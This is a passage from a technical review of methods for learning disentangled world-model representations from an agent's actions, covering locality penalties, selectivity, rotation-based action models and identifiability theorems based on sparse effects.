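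Bizzaro and Serafini write that blocked moves in the 8-puzzle are "rejected". This could mean that the program records a step in which the board stays the same, or that it draws another action. Suppose it records the unchanged steps and draws the four actions equally often. Two actions are blocked when the blank is in a corner, one when it is at the middle of an edge, and none when it is in the centre. Over a long random walk the blank would spend equal time in each cell, so a third of all transitions would change nothing.

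IceSlider, the other environment, almost certainly contains steps that change nothing. The agent moves on an 8×8 board of ice and slides in the chosen direction until a rock or the edge stops it, so choosing the same direction again has no effect. If the random actions are equally likely, at least a quarter of those after the first in each episode change nothing. The paper doesn't mention removing them.

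The lower limit has almost no influence on training. If no bit differs by more than 0.5, d is zero and stays zero under any small change to the encoder, so the penalty of 0.00024 is a constant with no gradient. The lower limit has an effect only once a bit differs by more than 0.5. With L = 1, it makes a single partial flip, of size 0.5 to 0.75, larger. On a blocked move this is the wrong direction, but the push is tiny.

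For the same reason, the lower limit cannot steer the encoder away from codes whose bits never flip, which is presumably its purpose. In IceSlider, a code that recorded only the rocks would be easy to predict and would never flip a bit within an episode, because rocks do not move. The lower limit increases the loss for that code but gives the encoder no gradient away from it, so any pressure to record the agent has to come from the other loss terms. L = 1 is only an example, since Bizzaro and Serafini tuned both limits for each experiment.

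### Results on two puzzles

The 8-puzzle training set has 30,000 transitions from random walks, which can visit at most about a sixth of the reachable boards. The test images use handwriting that does not appear in training. IceSlider has 40,000 training transitions, a tenth of the 400,000 that Agostinelli and Soltani used for the same puzzle. Both environments also have a version with Gaussian noise added to every pixel, with a spread of at least half the distance from black to white.

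Bizzaro and Serafini compared DWMR with three models that have decoders. The first is a plain autoencoder with a predictor. The second is a β-VAE, which adds random noise to the code and a penalty that pulls each bit's probability towards 0.5. The third uses DeepCubeAI's loss. All models for a given puzzle share the same encoder and predictor designs. A linear probe identifies the contents of each cell from either the encoding of the image or the predictor's output one step ahead, which they call imagination. They scored the probe by F1, which accounts for both missed and false identifications.

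They report that all three baselines did consistently worse than DWMR, and that DeepCubeAI's loss was the best of the three overall. Adding a decoder to DWMR improved some results further, so decoders do not seem harmful in themselves. On clean IceSlider images, the encodings scored as follows, averaged over ten runs:

- DWMR, with or without a decoder: 99 ± 2
- autoencoder: 96 ± 11
- β-VAE: 93 ± 10
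- DeepCubeAI's loss: 92 ± 14

Here the main difference is in reliability. The autoencoder's figures, for example, would fit nine almost perfect runs and one that scored about 65.

IceSlider is a weak test of the locality penalty, however, because the encoder already has locality built in. Its two convolutional layers divide the 64×64 image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, one for each cell of the board, and compute three bits from each block, so no bit can depend on more than one cell. A slide changes two cells, the one the agent leaves and the one where it stops, so on clean images it can flip at most 6 of the 192 bits. In the 8-puzzle, the encoder ends with fully connected layers, which let any bit depend on the whole board, so the model has to learn locality.

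A simple baseline for one-step prediction is to copy the current state. A legal move in the 8-puzzle leaves seven of nine cells unchanged, so copying a perfect code would get about 78% of the cells right, or 85% if the data include blocked moves. A probe recovered 95% of cells from DWMR's encodings of noisy images and 83% from its predictions. Copying those encodings would have scored roughly 74%, or 81% with blocked moves. The predictor therefore does better than copying, but how much better depends on whether "rejected" means that blocked moves were left out of the data. Predicting one step is also much easier than predicting thousands, as DeepCubeAI did on its own data.

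Training uses no labels, but Bizzaro and Serafini used them to choose the settings. For each model and each version of a puzzle, they picked the settings that let the probe read the predicted boards most accurately in a validation set, and the probe needs the true boards as labels. They tuned the baselines the same way, though DWMR has more settings to tune, including four penalty weights and the two limits of the window.

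### Training without the locality term

DWMR differs from the baselines in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the locality term. Bizzaro and Serafini therefore removed one component at a time and retrained on the 8-puzzle. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over ten runs, of the percentage of cells that the probe predicted correctly. Guessing would score about 11%.

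| Component removed | Clean, encoding | Clean, one step ahead | Noisy, encoding | Noisy, one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 ± 6 | 86 ± 5 | 95 ± 2 | 83 ± 3 |
| Variance term | 12 ± 0 | 12 ± 0 | 11 ± 1 | 11 ± 1 |
| Correlation term | 42 ± 8 | 39 ± 6 | 39 ± 4 | 35 ± 3 |
| Coskewness term | 56 ± 13 | 53 ± 11 | 67 ± 14 | 60 ± 11 |
| Locality term | 89 ± 15 | 82 ± 14 | 38 ± 24 | 33 ± 23 |
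| Slow copy of the encoder | 87 ± 15 | 81 ± 13 | 93 ± 2 | 79 ± 4 |

Without the variance term, the code collapses, and without the correlation or coskewness term, it no longer encodes much of the board. The effect of removing the locality term depends on whether the images are noisy. On clean images, encoding accuracy fell only from 93% to 89%, and only one run in ten got worse. The mean and spread are consistent with nine runs near 94% and one near 45%. On noisy images, accuracy fell from 95% to 38%, about as low as without the correlation term, and the runs varied widely.

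The penalty therefore makes learning more robust, at least with these settings. It does not seem to improve a typical run on clean images, where the other loss terms are usually enough for the code to represent the board.

The locality penalty may have improved the noisy result more by helping the encoder ignore noise than by constraining the effects of actions. It is the only one of the five terms that directly compares the encodings of two successive images. The prediction term treats the next code as fixed, so it trains the model to predict that code but does not directly make the code easier to predict. (DeepCubeAI's loss does both.) If all 64 bits followed random noise, about 32 would flip at every step, and with the example window the locality penalty would be 0.33, some 60 times the penalty for eight flips. A term that only pulled the codes of successive images together might therefore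 have helped just as much. Bizzaro and Serafini did not test such a term or report how many bits flip per move with or without the locality penalty.

Tuning is another possible explanation. The ablations use settings chosen with every term present, and the settings are not retuned when a term is removed. A model tuned from the start without the locality term might have balanced the other four better. The researchers also tuned the clean and noisy versions separately, so the noisy settings may have relied more on locality. They write that the effect appears to depend on the chosen settings.

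Bizzaro and Serafini also argue that the locality term encourages the model to disentangle independent factors, but linear probe scores cannot confirm this. They leave for future work the question of whether locality makes the learned transitions more modular and easier for people to read. The true boards they used for the probes would be enough for a first test. One could measure how well the position of a single tile, or the content of a single cell, predicts each bit, and then compare models trained with and without the penalty.

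## Objectives that tie each action or policy to one feature

DWMR limits how many bits an action flips but not which ones, so the same action may flip different bits in different states. An older approach assigns one latent variable, or feature, to each thing the agent can do. If one feature changes only when the agent moves sideways and another only when it moves up or down, the two features should match its horizontal and vertical position.

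### Selectivity

Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, call a factor independently controllable if some policy changes that factor and leaves the others alone. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Their model learns K features, f₁ to f_K, together with K policies, π₁ to π_K, and policy k should change only feature k. They measure this by selectivity, the share of the total change that falls on the paired feature:

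sel(s, a, k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ]

Here s is the current image, s′ is the next one, and E is an average over the next images that action a may produce. Suppose that moving right changes three features by 0.6, 0.1 and −0.1. The absolute changes sum to 0.8, so the first feature has a selectivity of 0.75 and the others 0.125 each. The first feature's selectivity reaches 1 only if the other two stop responding to the action.

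Because selectivity is a ratio, an encoder can't improve it by shrinking all changes, though that would easily satisfy a penalty on their size. Selectivity also distinguishes codes that predict equally well. If two features store the agent's position rotated by 45 degrees, a move to the right changes both equally, and neither scores more than 0.5.

The full loss adds an autoencoder, with g as the decoder:

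loss = E[ ½ ‖s − g(f(s))‖² ] − λ Σₖ E[ Σₐ πₖ(a|s) · log sel(s, a, k) ]

The encoder receives gradients directly through the selectivity formula, while the policies can be trained by reinforcement learning with selectivity as their reward. The decoder makes the code record things the agent can't control, such as a clock on the wall, but the loss does not disentangle them from one another. A longer paper on the method, *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), drops the logarithm.

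Both papers also describe a directed variant that removes the absolute value from the numerator. Policy k must then raise feature k, so moving left and moving right need separate features. In the example above, the third feature would score −0.125.

Bengio and colleagues present selectivity as a useful bias but do not prove that it recovers the true factors. Lachapelle and colleagues later proved that the true factors can be recovered, under certain conditions, when each action affects only a few of them.

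### Small worlds with a few controllable factors

In the simplest experiment, four actions move a 2×2 square around a 12×12 pixel image. With directed selectivity and four features, two features tracked the square's horizontal position and two its vertical position, and each policy learned to move the square in one direction. This held even when the environment ignored or randomly replaced the chosen action in up to half of all steps. A plain autoencoder also reconstructed the images but did not separate the coordinates.

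Four features for two factors is not a one-to-one code, however. If each pair consists of mirror images, such as x and −x, every move changes two features by the same amount, so each policy scores 0.5 and the four together score 2. Two perfect features and two constant ones would also score 2, so the version without a logarithm does not favour either code. For the directed variant, Bengio and colleagues use log(1 + sel), which gives the redundant code a higher score (1.62 versus 1.39).

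They also tried eight actions, including two identical "down" actions, a diagonal move and two that change the square's colour. Each policy concentrated on one action, and each feature came to respond to one action.

*Independently Controllable Factors* reports a test without the decoder, in which eight actions move two handwritten digits. For each of the four coordinates, at least one feature varied almost linearly with it, though learning was slower. Selectivity therefore seems able to prevent collapse by itself, presumably because a policy gets no reward if no feature ever changes. The evidence for all these results is mainly plots of features and policies. In these experiments, the agent could also control every factor that mattered.

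### From numbered features to directions

A numbered list of features suits a scene that always contains the same objects. If the objects vary, feature 3 can't always stand for the position of the cup. The researchers therefore replaced the number k with a vector φ, which a network generates from the current latent state h and random noise. Each φ is an arrow in latent space, and its policy should move the latent state along that arrow. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, define the reward as

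S(h, φ) = E[ log( A(φ) / average of A over all candidate arrows ) ], with A(φ) = exp(−‖h′ − h − φ‖² / 2σ²)

Suppose four arrows of length 1 point right, left, up and down, and σ² = 2, the value Thomas and colleagues used for two latent variables. If a policy moves the state exactly along the arrow pointing right, A is 1 for that arrow, 0.37 for the one pointing left and 0.61 for the other two. The average is 0.65 and the reward is 0.44. If all four arrows were the same, the reward would be 0.

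This version no longer requires each arrow to change a single variable. Rotating the latent space and all its arrows together leaves every distance, and so every reward, the same. The researchers tested it with two latent variables in MazeBase, a set of simple 2D games, and the directions for horizontal and vertical movement were perpendicular. But according to *Independently Controllable Factors*, the network's final layer places the arrows at the corners of a hypercube, which for two variables is a square, so each move changes both variables equally, as in the earlier example of a mixed code with an MCC of 0.71.

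The arrows also form a simple world model, because adding an arrow to the current latent state predicts the next state. In the experiment with single moves, Thomas and colleagues allowed only moves that were possible from the agent's current position. Otherwise, a fixed arrow would be wrong whenever something blocked the agent.

Thomas and colleagues then extended the method to policies that last three steps. The network that generates the arrows repeatedly collapsed, producing only a few of the possible changes, and the policies often converged to a single action too early. They describe the algorithm as unstable and suggest that it may separate the features too strictly.

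These objectives are difficult to optimize partly because the features and policies have to be learned together. A policy's reward depends on features that are still changing, and the features adapt to what the policies do. Some factors also can't be controlled most of the time. In the 8-puzzle, a single move can shift tile 3 only if the tile is next to the blank, which is true of one board in three. On all other boards, a one-step policy for that tile has zero selectivity, however good the encoder is.

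Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the joint problem by starting from known factors. In their example of a car, one part of a skill controls the speed, another the steering and a third the headlights. The reward for each part is

I(its own factor; part) − λ · I(all other factors; part)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. They set λ to 0.1 so that the penalty doesn't stop an agent from, say, moving a tool in order to move an object. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) reports that dependencies between factors can make such skills conflict, and adds adjustable weights for the factors. These methods learn disentangled behaviour, but they need a disentangled state to begin with.

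### Actions as rotations

In *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments* (2020), Quessard, Barrett and Clements learn one fixed transformation of the latent space for each action, using recorded random actions instead of learned policies. They follow the group-based definition of disentanglement that Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2018. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of an object. If the group splits into independent parts, such as horizontal and vertical movement, a disentangled latent space splits into matching subspaces, and each part of the group acts on only one subspace.

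Still images are not enough to find such a structure. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) gives the example of an agent that changes colour in a cycle. The same set of images could come from a world where red turns green, then blue, or from one where red turns blue, then green.

They also proved that a grid whose edges wrap around needs four latent variables rather than two for every action to act linearly. With one variable, repeatedly adding a fixed amount never returns to the start, and repeatedly multiplying by a fixed number does so only if that number is 1 or −1. In a plane, however, rotating by 36 degrees returns to the start after ten steps. Each cyclic factor therefore needs two variables, which define a plane, and its value is an angle in that plane.

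Caselles-Dupré and colleagues assigned each action to a plane by hand. When they let the model learn the whole matrix for each action, the actions were still linear, but the model mixed the two coordinates. Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020) found in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* that six standard image models did not generally learn these planes either. On a score of how independently the actions operate, where 1 is best, the model with assigned planes reached 0.93 and the six others scored between 0.29 and 0.81. Painter and colleagues then proposed a method that, unlike the earlier ones, needs no action labels.

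Quessard and colleagues replace the assignment by hand with a penalty. Their encoder places every image on a sphere in n dimensions, and each action a is a product of rotations, one for each pair of dimensions:

g_a = Π R_ij(θᵃ_ij), over all pairs i < j

With n = 4 there are six planes, so each action has six learned angles. Training encodes one image, applies the rotations for the next few actions, decodes the result after each step and compares it with the real image. The entanglement penalty is

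L_ent = Σₐ Σ (θᵃ_ij)², leaving out the largest angle of each action

An action that rotates one plane by 0.63 radians and two others by 0.1 each adds 0.02 to the penalty. An action that rotates only one plane adds nothing, however large the angle.

### What the learned planes mean

The main test uses a ball on a 10×10 grid whose edges wrap around. The entanglement L_ent was 0.00012 with the penalty and 0.32 without it. If the angles are in radians, 0.32 is equivalent to one unwanted rotation of about 16 degrees for each of the four actions, and 0.00012 is equivalent to one unwanted rotation of about a third of a degree for each.

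The learned angles are better evidence of disentanglement than a low value of L_ent, since training minimized L_ent. The actions "up" and "down" rotated the plane of dimensions 1 and 4 by 36 degrees in opposite directions, and "left" and "right" did the same in the plane of dimensions 2 and 3. Ten such steps make a full circle, which matches the ball's ten positions along each axis, although nobody gave the model this number. A person can therefore read the ball's height as an angle in one plane and its horizontal position as an angle in the other.

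The penalty treats each action separately, so it doesn't require "up" and "left" to use different planes. That constraint has to come from the environment. Going up then left leads to the same place as going left then up, but the order of two rotations usually matters if their planes share one dimension. If both actions used the same plane, a single angle would have to represent both coordinates, and for ten steps in either direction to return to the start, different positions would have to share a code.

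Each move changes only one factor but still changes two of the four latent variables. A measure such as MCC, which matches each factor to one variable, would underrate this code.

The method also worked when the model received the ball's position as a list of 100 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1, so that no two observations overlapped. Image models trained without actions found no structure in these observations. In another test, six actions rotated a 3D teapot by 72 degrees and two changed the background through five colours. The representation used two dimensions for the colour and three for the rotations. Rotations about different axes cannot have separate subspaces, because they don't combine independently.

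On a 5×5 grid, the rotation models also predicted long sequences better than a model that encoded and decoded an image at every step, and the entanglement penalty improved them further. But the angles do not always show how many values a factor has. In tests with images of cars and simple shapes, each factor had five values, but three of the four moved by 36 degrees per step. Five steps then make only half a circle, so the decoder has to draw the same image for opposite points. Someone who read only the angles would conclude that these factors had ten values.

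The number of angles per action grows with the square of the number of dimensions, from 6 with 4 dimensions to 4,950 with 100. Quessard and colleagues expect this to become a bottleneck.

### Why a wall breaks the rotation

Fixed rotations cannot represent a wall. In a row of ten squares that ends at a wall, "right" takes the agent from square 9 to square 10 but leaves an agent on square 10 where it is. A rotation never takes two different codes to the same code, so if each square has one code, squares 9 and 10 must have the same code. The same argument applies to any transformation that can be undone. It also rules out a fixed rotation for "up" in the 8-puzzle, because "up" moves the blank from the centre to the top row but does nothing once the blank is there.

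In *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023) measured how much a wall complicates the description by counting the distinct effects that sequences of moves can have. Two sequences have the same effect if they lead to the same place from every starting point. A 2×2 grid that wraps around has four such effects, which form a group. Adding one wall raises the number to 26, and the effects no longer form a group. The agent can still undo every move, but how it does so depends on where it started.

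Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that adding an object to their grid also breaks the symmetry, but only near the object. To handle such partial symmetries, Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón use groupoids in *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (2026). In a groupoid, a transformation need only apply between particular states. Their agent learned faster than standard Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, in large or dense environments with strong partial symmetries.

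*World Models as Group Actions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption that actions form a group, and trains large video models for navigation with three additional rules. A zero action should leave the latent state unchanged, an action followed by its inverse should restore it, and two ways of dividing up the same movement should end in the same place. Training with these rules made the generated motion more consistent without reducing image quality. However, the rules do not assign actions to particular variables, and the inverse rule is false when a wall blocks the first step.

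### Building known symmetries in

Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space*, let the effect of an action depend on the state. Their model predicts

next z = z ⊕ Δ(z, a)

where Δ is a learned step. For ordinary variables, ⊕ is addition. For variables that the user declares to be angles, the sum wraps around at 2π, so a cyclic factor needs one variable instead of a plane. Because Δ depends on z, it can be zero at a wall.

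The user also lists the latent variables that each action should not change, and a sparsity term penalizes the size of Δ on those variables. In MiniGrid, a grid world seen from above, the agent can turn right or move forward. The latent state has one angle for the agent's orientation and two ordinary variables for its position. The user specifies that turning should not change the position and that moving forward should not change the orientation. The separation between orientation and position therefore comes from the user's list, whereas with Quessard and colleagues' penalty, the model has to learn which dimensions each action needs.

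Delliaux and colleagues tested predictions on transitions held out of training. The table gives the percentage of these transitions for which the true next state ranked first among the candidates.

| Environment | With built-in structure | Without it, same number of latent variables |
|---|---|---|
| Torus, a 5×5 grid that wraps around | 96 ± 8 | 56 ± 8 |
| MiniGrid, 5×5 | 86 ± 14 | 13 ± 6 |
| VizDoom, a 3D game seen in first person | 81 ± 4 | 59 ± 5 |

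VizDoom is the most convincing of the three environments because the model had to compress colour images into three variables and the full data set had 100,000 transitions. All three experiments compare models with and without the built-in structure as a whole, so they do not isolate the effect of the sparsity term.

Delliaux and colleagues' MiniGrid test is tiny and probably includes no moves into walls, although their model can represent walls. The 5×5 board has 200 combinations of position, orientation and action, of which 20 are forward moves into the edge. They held out 10% of the "valid" transitions, and their scores are consistent with a test set of 18, which is 10% of the 180 transitions that remain without blocked moves.

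## Why sparse effects can reveal the true variables

Suppose a world contains two sliders, with positions z₁ and z₂, and an agent has two actions. One moves the first slider by 1 and the other moves the second slider by 1. If a model stores z₁ and z₂ themselves, each action changes one coordinate. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the model stores

- u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
- w = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Moving the first slider changes u and w by 0.71 each, and moving the second changes u by 0.71 and w by −0.71. Both codes allow perfect predictions, but over the two actions the true code changes a total of two coordinates and the rotated code changes four. Minimizing the number of changed coordinates therefore selects the true axes.

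The same argument rules out every other linear mixture. The changes that the two actions cause form the columns of a 2×2 matrix. If the code keeps all the information about the sliders, this matrix is invertible, so every row and column has a nonzero entry, which requires at least two nonzero entries in total. If there are exactly two, each coordinate is a rescaled copy of one slider. A code that stores z₁ + z₂ and z₂, for example, has three nonzero entries.

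Penalizing the size of the changes would not always work as well. A penalty on squared changes would not favor the true code, because a rotation preserves lengths and the squares add up to 2 in both codes. The absolute changes add up to 2 in the true code and 2.83 in the rotated one, but penalizing them helps only if something else stops the model from shrinking its whole code. The second action is necessary too. With only the first, a code that stored z₁ + 5z₂ and z₂ would change in just one coordinate, even though that coordinate mixes the sliders.

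Recent theorems on world models leave this kind of rotation undetermined. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that a model trained to predict its next latent state from the current one and the action can recover the true state up to a rotation or reflection. The proof assumes linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, images that fully determine the state, and sufficiently varied actions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives a similar linear guarantee for LeJEPA, a training method without a decoder that pushes the latent states towards a round Gaussian. A rotation does not harm planning if the cost depends only on distances between states, as the same paper points out, but sparsity matters when someone needs the individual variables.

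### Comparing a scene before and after an action

A model that learns from images could also mix the variables nonlinearly, so a proof has to rule that out too. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, do so for pairs of images taken just before and just after an action. In their running example, an agent moves several balls. A scene with latent variables z appears as an image x = g(z). Action k adds a fixed but unknown vector δₖ to z, which produces a second image x̃ₖ. Training looks for an encoder f and a guess δ′ₖ for each action such that, in every scene,

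f(x̃ₖ) = f(x) + δ′ₖ

To rule out collapse, Ahuja and colleagues require the guesses to point in as many independent directions as there are latent variables.

Even without sparsity, if the true actions also point in enough independent directions, this makes the learned variables a linear mixture of the true ones plus a constant, ẑ = Az + c. Roughly, the reason is that equal steps in z have to produce equal steps in ẑ wherever they start, which a curved map usually cannot do. One exception is the map z + 0.1 sin(2πz), which is curved but still advances by exactly 1 whenever z increases by 1. A technical assumption in the proof excludes such maps.

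Sparsity then removes the mixing. The guesses and the true changes are related by δ′ₖ = Aδₖ. If each action changes one latent variable, and training allows only guesses with one nonzero entry, then A has one nonzero entry in each row and column, as with the sliders. Nobody has to specify which variable an action changes or by how much. But if training allows two nonzero entries when each action changes only one variable, the variables may stay mixed in blocks of two.

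Some actions change several variables at once. If every push moves one ball both horizontally and vertically, the code separates the balls but may mix the two coordinates of each ball. To separate the balls, the method also needs labels that show which pushes act on the same block of variables.

Overlapping blocks can also separate the coordinates. Suppose the agent sometimes pushes a single ball, sometimes changes the x coordinates of both balls, and sometimes changes both y coordinates. The pushes on single balls imply that the learned coordinate for x₁ has the form a₁x₁ + a₂y₁ + a₃. The changes to both x coordinates imply that it has the form b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃. These expressions can agree at all positions only if a₂ and b₂ are zero, so the learned coordinate depends on x₁ alone.

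In general, the method recovers variables up to the smallest blocks in which the pushes intersect. With four variables and pushes that change {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}, each variable is the only one shared by some two of these sets, so the method separates all four even though no push changes only one. Each pair needs pushes in two independent directions, so this takes eight pushes, compared with four when each push changes a single variable.

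Ahuja and colleagues tested these results on computer-drawn images of two to four balls. When each move changed a single coordinate, the MCC was at least 0.97. When each move changed two coordinates and the moves covered every possible pair, it was between 0.86 and 0.93. They fixed the sparsity of the guesses in advance, so they did not need a penalty to find it.

The most restrictive condition is that an action shifts the state by the same vector in every scene. This condition rules out walls and the 8-puzzle, as do the fixed rotations of Quessard and colleagues. The main version of the theory also requires every scene to undergo every action, so an agent would have to return to the same state repeatedly. Ahuja and colleagues argue that one action per scene is enough if similar scenes receive different actions. In a test with 20 uniformly distributed variables that changed one at a time,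 using one action per scene reduced the MCC from 0.99 to 0.82.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for pairs of images with no record of actions. In the second image of each pair, k factors take new random values and the rest stay the same. The factors must be independent, which Ahuja and colleagues do not require, but the changes need not have a fixed size. The theorem requires knowing k, but not which factors changed.

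It also has an intersection condition, which requires that for every factor i, there is some chance that i is the only factor unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs of images. For example, if exactly one of three factors changes in each pair, the possible sets of unchanged factors are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and any two different sets share exactly one factor.

Taken literally, this condition excludes very sparse changes in larger scenes. If one of four factors changes, each pair of images has three unchanged factors, and any two such sets of three share at least two factors. With ten factors, at least five would have to change. Intersecting more than two sets would presumably remove this restriction, but the restriction still shows that the argument depends more on variety in which factors change together than on how few change.

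Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice, and their training method does not require k to be known. For each pair of images, the method measures how much the encoder's output for each latent variable differs between the two images. If a variable's difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, the method replaces both of its outputs with their average. For example, if the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0, the midpoint is 1.55, so averaging gives each of the first three variables the same value in both images. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 15,000 models on five data sets and found that such pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably.

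### When everything may change at once

An agent in a changing environment cannot compare the same scene with and without its action. While the agent steers a robot, for example, a ball may be rolling for unrelated reasons. The theory of Lachapelle and colleagues allows every latent variable to change at every step, because it defines an action as affecting a variable only if the action changes the probability distribution of that variable's next value.

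In their model, each image is x = f(z) + noise, where z is the vector of latent variables and f is the true decoder. The next value of each latent variable depends on some of the past variables and some of the actions. Given the past and the actions, these next values are independent of one another. The action graph has an arrow from each action to every variable it affects. A learned model has its own decoder f̂, its own transition probabilities and its own graph.

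To compare the two models, Lachapelle and colleagues define the entanglement map

v(ẑ) = f⁻¹(f̂(ẑ))

The map v takes a learned latent state ẑ, decodes it into an image with the learned decoder, and recovers the true latent state from that image. For the sliders, v is the 45-degree rotation. The learned representation is disentangled if, under v, each true factor depends on exactly one learned variable.

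Let q(z | past, a) be the logarithm of the probability density of the next true state, and q̂ the same for the learned model. If both models give every sequence of images the same probability, then

q̂(ẑ | past, a) = q(v(ẑ) | v(past), a) + log |det Dv(ẑ)|

Dv is the Jacobian of v. The last term corrects for the way v stretches or compresses space. Now take the derivative with respect to the latent state and then with respect to the action. The last term does not contain the action, so it disappears, which leaves

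Ĥ = Dvᵀ H

The entry of H for factor i and action ℓ is ∂²q / ∂zᵢ∂a_ℓ. Because the factors vary independently given the past and the action, q is a sum with one term per factor, and an action appears only in the terms of the factors it affects. H therefore has a zero wherever the true action graph has no arrow, and Ĥ likewise has a zero wherever the learned graph has no arrow. The equation relating H and Ĥ thus links the sparsity of the two graphs to the sparsity of the map between the codes.

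Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ push the sliders by continuous amounts, and each slider's next position has Gaussian noise with variance σ². Then H has 1/σ² in two entries and zeros elsewhere. In the rotated code, all four entries of Ĥ are ±0.71/σ², so the learned graph needs four arrows instead of two. These are the same counts as before, but the equation gives them without pairs of images showing the same scene with and without the action.

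The theorem's three main premises are that the learned model fits the data perfectly, that each action has "sufficient influence" on the factors it affects, and that the learned graph has no more arrows than the true one. Sufficient influence means that an action's effects vary enough across situations for its column of H to point in as many independent directions as there are factors that the action affects.

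The proof shows that the learned graph must contain a counterpart of every true arrow. Because Dv is invertible, each true factor can be paired with a different learned variable on which it depends. Sufficient influence prevents the effects of an action from cancelling out in the equation, so an action that affects a factor must also have an arrow to the paired variable. The learned graph is not allowed to have more arrows than the true one, so these are all the arrows it has. Therefore, v cannot contain any dependence that would create another arrow.

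### Which factors may stay mixed

A true factor can depend on the learned counterpart of another factor only if every action that affects the first factor also affects the second. Otherwise, the dependence would add an arrow to the learned graph. The same rule limits which true factors a learned variable can depend on. The table applies the rule to three examples from Lachapelle and colleagues.

| Environment | True factor | Actions that affect it | Learned variables it may depend on |
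|---|---|---|---|
| One action per factor | 1 | a | 1 |
| | 2 | b | 2 |
| | 3 | c | 3 |
| Only the robot is under control | tree | none | tree, robot, ball |
| | robot | a | robot |
| | ball | none | tree, robot, ball |
| Each action affects a different pair | 1 | a, b | 1 |
| | 2 | a, c | 2 |
| | 3 | b, c | 3 |

With one action per factor, no two factors respond to the same action, so every factor gets its own learned variable.

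When the agent controls only the robot, the rule isolates only the robot's position. No action affects the tree or the ball, so the condition "every action that affects the tree also affects the robot" holds trivially. The rule therefore allows the other two learned variables to mix all three positions.

This mixing can happen. Suppose the tree and the ball take new random positions at every step, drawn independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero, and the representation rotates this pair of positions by an angle equal to the robot's position. Rotation does not change the pair's joint distribution, so the action does not change the distribution of the two new coordinates. The action graph still has a single arrow and the fit is still perfect, but each new coordinate depends on all three positions.

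In the last example, action a affects factors 1 and 2, action b affects 1 and 3, and action c affects 2 and 3. Factor 1 cannot depend on the second learned variable, because b affects factor 1 but not factor 2. It cannot depend on the third either, because a affects factor 1 but not factor 3. The same reasoning applies to the other factors. The code is therefore completely disentangled, even though every action affects two factors. The block theorems of Ahuja and colleagues do not cover this case, because they require sets of pairs that divide the variables without overlap, which is impossible with three variables.

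Lachapelle and colleagues give a general test for complete disentanglement, called the graphical criterion. When only actions are used, the test looks at every action that affects a given factor and the set of factors each of those actions affects. For each factor, the intersection of these sets must contain only that factor. In the example with pairs, the sets for factor 1 are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, whose intersection is {1}. This test closely resembles the intersection conditions for paired images.

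The full criterion also uses sparse dependencies between factors. It adds two groups of sets to the intersection:

- for each current factor that influences factor i, the set of factors it influences
- for each next-step factor that i influences, the set of factors that influence it

In the scene with the tree, the robot and the ball, the only influences between factors are from the tree to the robot and from both to the ball. These dependencies separate all three factors, even without actions. If the robot also follows the ball, the two influence each other, and their separation is no longer guaranteed. These results need a separate sufficient-influence condition for the dependencies between factors.

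*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version of the theory, which required the true graph to pass this test. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) removed that requirement and described which factors can stay mixed when the graph fails the test. Both papers cover a limited class of distributions, such as Gaussians with fixed variance, while the extended version covers general smooth densities.

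Partial disentanglement may be the most one can expect for objects. If the same pushes affect both of a ball's coordinates, each coordinate may depend on both learned variables. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien note that one typically cannot recover the axes along which an object's position is measured, but can separate that object from the others. This mixing can also go in only one direction. If one button affects a door and a lamp, and another affects only the lamp, the door's true state may depend on the learned variable for the lamp, but the lamp's true state depends only on its own learned variable.

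The rule can hold even when each action affects many factors. With four actions, six factors can each respond to a different pair of actions, and no pair contains another. All six then separate if the other assumptions hold, even though each action affects three of them. By the same counting, ten actions could separate up to 252 factors, with each action affecting half of them. The rule depends on different factors responding to different sets of actions. The sparsity requirement is that the learned graph have no more arrows than the true one, however many that is.

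Conversely, if every action affects every factor, the rule allows any mixture of the factors. The 8-puzzle and the robots that Pandaram and colleagues measured have such action graphs, so a fixed action graph does not guarantee disentanglement in these environments.

### Conditions that are hard to meet

Sufficient influence is easy to satisfy when an action affects one factor, because any effect is enough. When it affects several, the proportions between the effects must vary. If an action a shifts the means of two Gaussian factors by a and a², the relevant entries of H are proportional to 1 and 2a. These are (1, 0) at a = 0 and (1, 2) at a = 1, which are linearly independent, so the condition holds. If the shifts were a and 2a, the entries would always be proportional to (1, 2), and the condition would fail. Lachapelle and colleagues show that it fails this way whenever an action's effects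 on several factors are purely linear and nothing else varies.

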